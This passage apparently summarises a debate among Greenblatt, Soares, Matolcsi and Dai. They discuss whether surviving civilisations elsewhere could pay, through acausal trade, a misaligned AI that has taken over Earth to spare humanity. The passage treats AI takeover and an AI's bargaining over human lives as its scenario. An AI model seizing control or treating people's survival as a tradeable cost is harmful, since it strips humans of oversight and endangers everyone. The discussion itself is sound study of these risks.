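Greenblatt thinks trade can work without making the AI doubt that it is real. The AI would have to value resources roughly in proportion to their quantity and use updateless decision theory or something like it, and distant civilisations would have to predict its choices accurately enough. If they can predict its choices without simulating it, they also avoid creating an AI that might suffer. In his example, the AI gives up less than a hundred-millionth of its universe to spare people and can expect a millionth of another universe of equal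 weight in return, a net gain of at least 99 parts in a hundred million.

To judge whether anyone would have the resources for this, Greenblatt assumed that evolved life controls 1% of everything, which he considered conservative, and would use a millionth of that to save others. That is a hundred-millionth of everything, which he thought would accomplish a lot.

Soares at first thought the AI would reject such a deal, but he had misunderstood how little Matolcsi was asking for. He then accepted that a surviving civilisation's offer would be worthwhile if it exceeded what the AI would give up by keeping people alive. He still doubted that survivors would be rich enough to save everyone, and he expected rival bids. For example, an AI in another branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this one turned its last planet into staples. Matolcsi expects few such bids for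 Earth, because other AIs would have no special reason to want it.

Greenblatt found a weakness in his own version. During the takeover or soon after it, an AI would have to decide whether to spare people, and it might not yet be able to predict what a distant civilisation would do. If its choice did not depend on what that civilisation would pay, the civilisation would have no reason to pay anything. Greenblatt thought a binding commitment from humanity might solve this, but Dai doubts that anyone alive today can make one.
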